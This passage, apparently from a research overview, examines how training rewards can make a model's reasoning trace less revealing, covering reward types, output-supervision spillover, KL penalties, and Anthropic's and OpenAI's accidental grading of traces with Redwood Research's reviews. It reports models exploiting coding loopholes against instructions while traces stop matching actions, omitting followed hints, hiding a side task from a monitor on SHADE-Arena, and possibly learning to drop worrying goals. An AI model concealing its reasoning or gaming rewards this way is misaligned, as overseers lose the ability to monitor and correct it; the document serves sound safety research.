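| Reward on the trace | Type | Expected effect |
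|---|---|---|
| A bonus for stating which side is up after each person | Aligned | The trace shows the steps more reliably |
| A bonus for writing in all capitals | Orthogonal | The trace looks different but contains the same steps |
| A penalty for mentioning heads or tails | In conflict | The trace loses the steps, or the model loses accuracy |

With three people, the model can probably keep track of the coin without writing anything, so it can satisfy both rewards by leaving out the steps. With 300 people, tracking the coin this way would take far more serial work than the model's layers can do, so it would have to incur the penalty, get more answers wrong or find another way to write the same information. An in-conflict reward is therefore most likely to go unnoticed on easy problems.

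Rewarding acceptable thoughts or penalizing unwanted ones can make models omit the unwanted thoughts from their reasoning without changing their behaviour. If the answer reward still reinforces that behaviour, it conflicts with the penalty on the reasoning.

The framework also helps classify rewards from real training runs. DeepSeek-AI's language reward is close to orthogonal, though the small loss on code suggests a slight conflict. A length penalty is in conflict when the model needs a long derivation, which is consistent with GPT-OSS-120B losing coverage under compression. R1's harmlessness reward would be aligned for most requests, because safe reasoning tends to lead to a safe answer.

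The main assumption is that models start out writing down the reasoning they use, which an orthogonal reward should then leave in place. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned fewer than half of the hints they followed. For such models, an orthogonal reward could preserve a trace that already omits something important. Classifying the reward also requires knowing what reasoning leads to a good answer. This is easy for a coin problem but much harder for medical advice, where a judge might penalize a blunt but necessary step.

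### When a reward for the answer changes the trace

The spillover described earlier can also make a trace less revealing. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) penalized unwanted content only in the answer and found that the content could also disappear from the trace.

They give two reasons: the model generalizes from acceptable answers to acceptable traces, and training reinforces a trace together with the answer it leads to.

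Drori and colleagues tested two remedies. They used separate models for the trace and the answer to stop the generalization, and applied the answer's penalty only to the answer's tokens to stop the joint reinforcement. The remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training did.

The second remedy is almost the reverse of Jia and colleagues' method, which updated the weights only through the trace. Adding a penalty for unwanted answers to their method could be risky, because the penalty would then act only on the trace. A developer would have to decide separately for each part of the reward whether it should shape the reasoning.

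The KL penalty may also put pressure on the trace, because it applies there even if the reward scores only the answer. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models in a coding environment with loopholes, which the models learned to use even though the prompt told them not to. The traces stopped matching what the model did in a run with a KL penalty, but not in a run without one.

A likely explanation is that the KL penalty discourages text about breaking an instruction because the reference model seldom writes it. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, the penalty would act as a trace reward in conflict with the answer reward. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from two runs, and random differences between them could have caused the contrast. The effect is still worth checking because preference training often includes a KL penalty.

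### Anthropic's accidental rewards on traces

Developers who intend to keep rewards away from the trace don't always succeed. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let reward code read the traces in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, doing office work, and solving a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the code passed the trace to a preference model, so the scores used in preference training could reflect the reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

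Traces also influenced part of the imitation data, because Anthropic had filtered some transcripts from earlier models with tools that could read the traces. Filtering doesn't reward a trace directly, but it could have a similar effect because the model learns only from the examples that pass.

Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's trace with a paraphrase and performance didn't suffer, so the model wasn't relying on a hidden meaning in its wording, at least in mathematics. The test can't detect a missing step, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

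Anthropic also found that some useful computation never appears in the trace. Recent Claude models do slightly better when they can process filler such as "1 2 3" before answering, though the model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 did not. Anthropic believes that the filler helps only with work the model can do in parallel, not with a long series of dependent steps.

The company later revised its estimates. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the new figures, from the company's August report, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The last column gives the chance that a random sample of 100 episodes would have included at least one affected episode.

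| Model | Episodes in which the reward could depend on the trace | Chance of finding one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The new figures count affected episodes that were used for training, which may be why the Mythos Preview figure is below 8%. They are lower bounds, since Anthropic found more leaks after it thought it had fixed almost all of them. According to a news story on Webull, new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding an affected one.

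Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic now believes the leaks made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor on SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic found no sign that the reasoning traces had become less faithful. A generally more capable model could also do better at this test, so a second training run without the leaks would be the clearest way to isolate the cause.

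#### Redwood's criticism

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticized Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The critique dates the problem back to Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to keep rewards from depending on reasoning traces. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

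Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have exposed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a process to catch most such errors beforehand would have taken a couple of weeks. It proposes reading about 100 random inputs to the reward function and, as a second check, changing only the trace in a sample of episodes to see whether the reward changes. The second check is easier to automate, so it can cover enough episodes to find a rare leak. If the reward model's scores vary between runs, the evaluator also has to score the unchanged episodes twice to measure that variation.

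One of Redwood's researchers doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude's traces reveal less than OpenAI's. The researcher thinks Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its trace and its reply, and sometimes reasons in the reply, so ordinary rewards for replies affect both. The researcher also expects training on traces to change whether a model writes down reasoning it could do internally more than it changes how well the model can reason without writing. If so, the damage should mostly be missing steps on easier problems.

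### OpenAI's disclosure

The same Redwood Research article praised OpenAI for apparently not letting traces affect its rewards. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors and found that it had made them too. Graders, the language models that score outputs, had read the trace in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear drop in monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

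OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research and added information in response to Redwood's comments. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main pieces of evidence. First, access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Second, OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Neither piece of evidence measures whether the traces kept all their steps.

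The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and says the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a small effect on something the model seldom writes about is hard to rule out.

#### How small an effect the tests could detect

OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning trace with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read the trace but had slightly different prompts. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that changing the prompt alone makes graders disagree 3% of the time. If so, this comparison can't detect whether reading the trace changes the score 1% of the time.

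For a more precise measurement, Redwood suggests taking the average difference between rewards given with and without the trace and dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward. The average should use absolute differences, because otherwise a grader that raised some scores and lowered others by the same amount would appear to ignore the trace.

Even a very small effect could matter in a large enough training run. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood supposes that the model mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of those attempts and got a lower reward each time. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall. (The review gives 150 in a million, ten times too high.) If the run contained ten trillion tokens, a size Redwood considers possible, those attempts would contain about 150 million tokens. The model might learn to leave out such goals, while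 the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

OpenAI has some evidence against this. It deliberately trained models with graders that judged traces, and various properties of the traces didn't change. In all but one of these experiments, the grader influenced more samples than in any released model. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties tested, such as how confident the trace sounds. But other properties may change sooner, and the author would like to see the experiments repeated on rare admissions. The author personally estimates a chance of about 3% that the accidental training suppressed such admissions.

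Redwood also thinks that spillover from rewards on answers and inheritance from older models may matter more than these accidents. OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of older ones, so a model could learn to leave out the same things as its predecessor even if no reward in its own training depended on the trace. Comparing checkpoints from before and after an alignment stage wouldn't reveal inherited omissions, because both checkpoints would have them.
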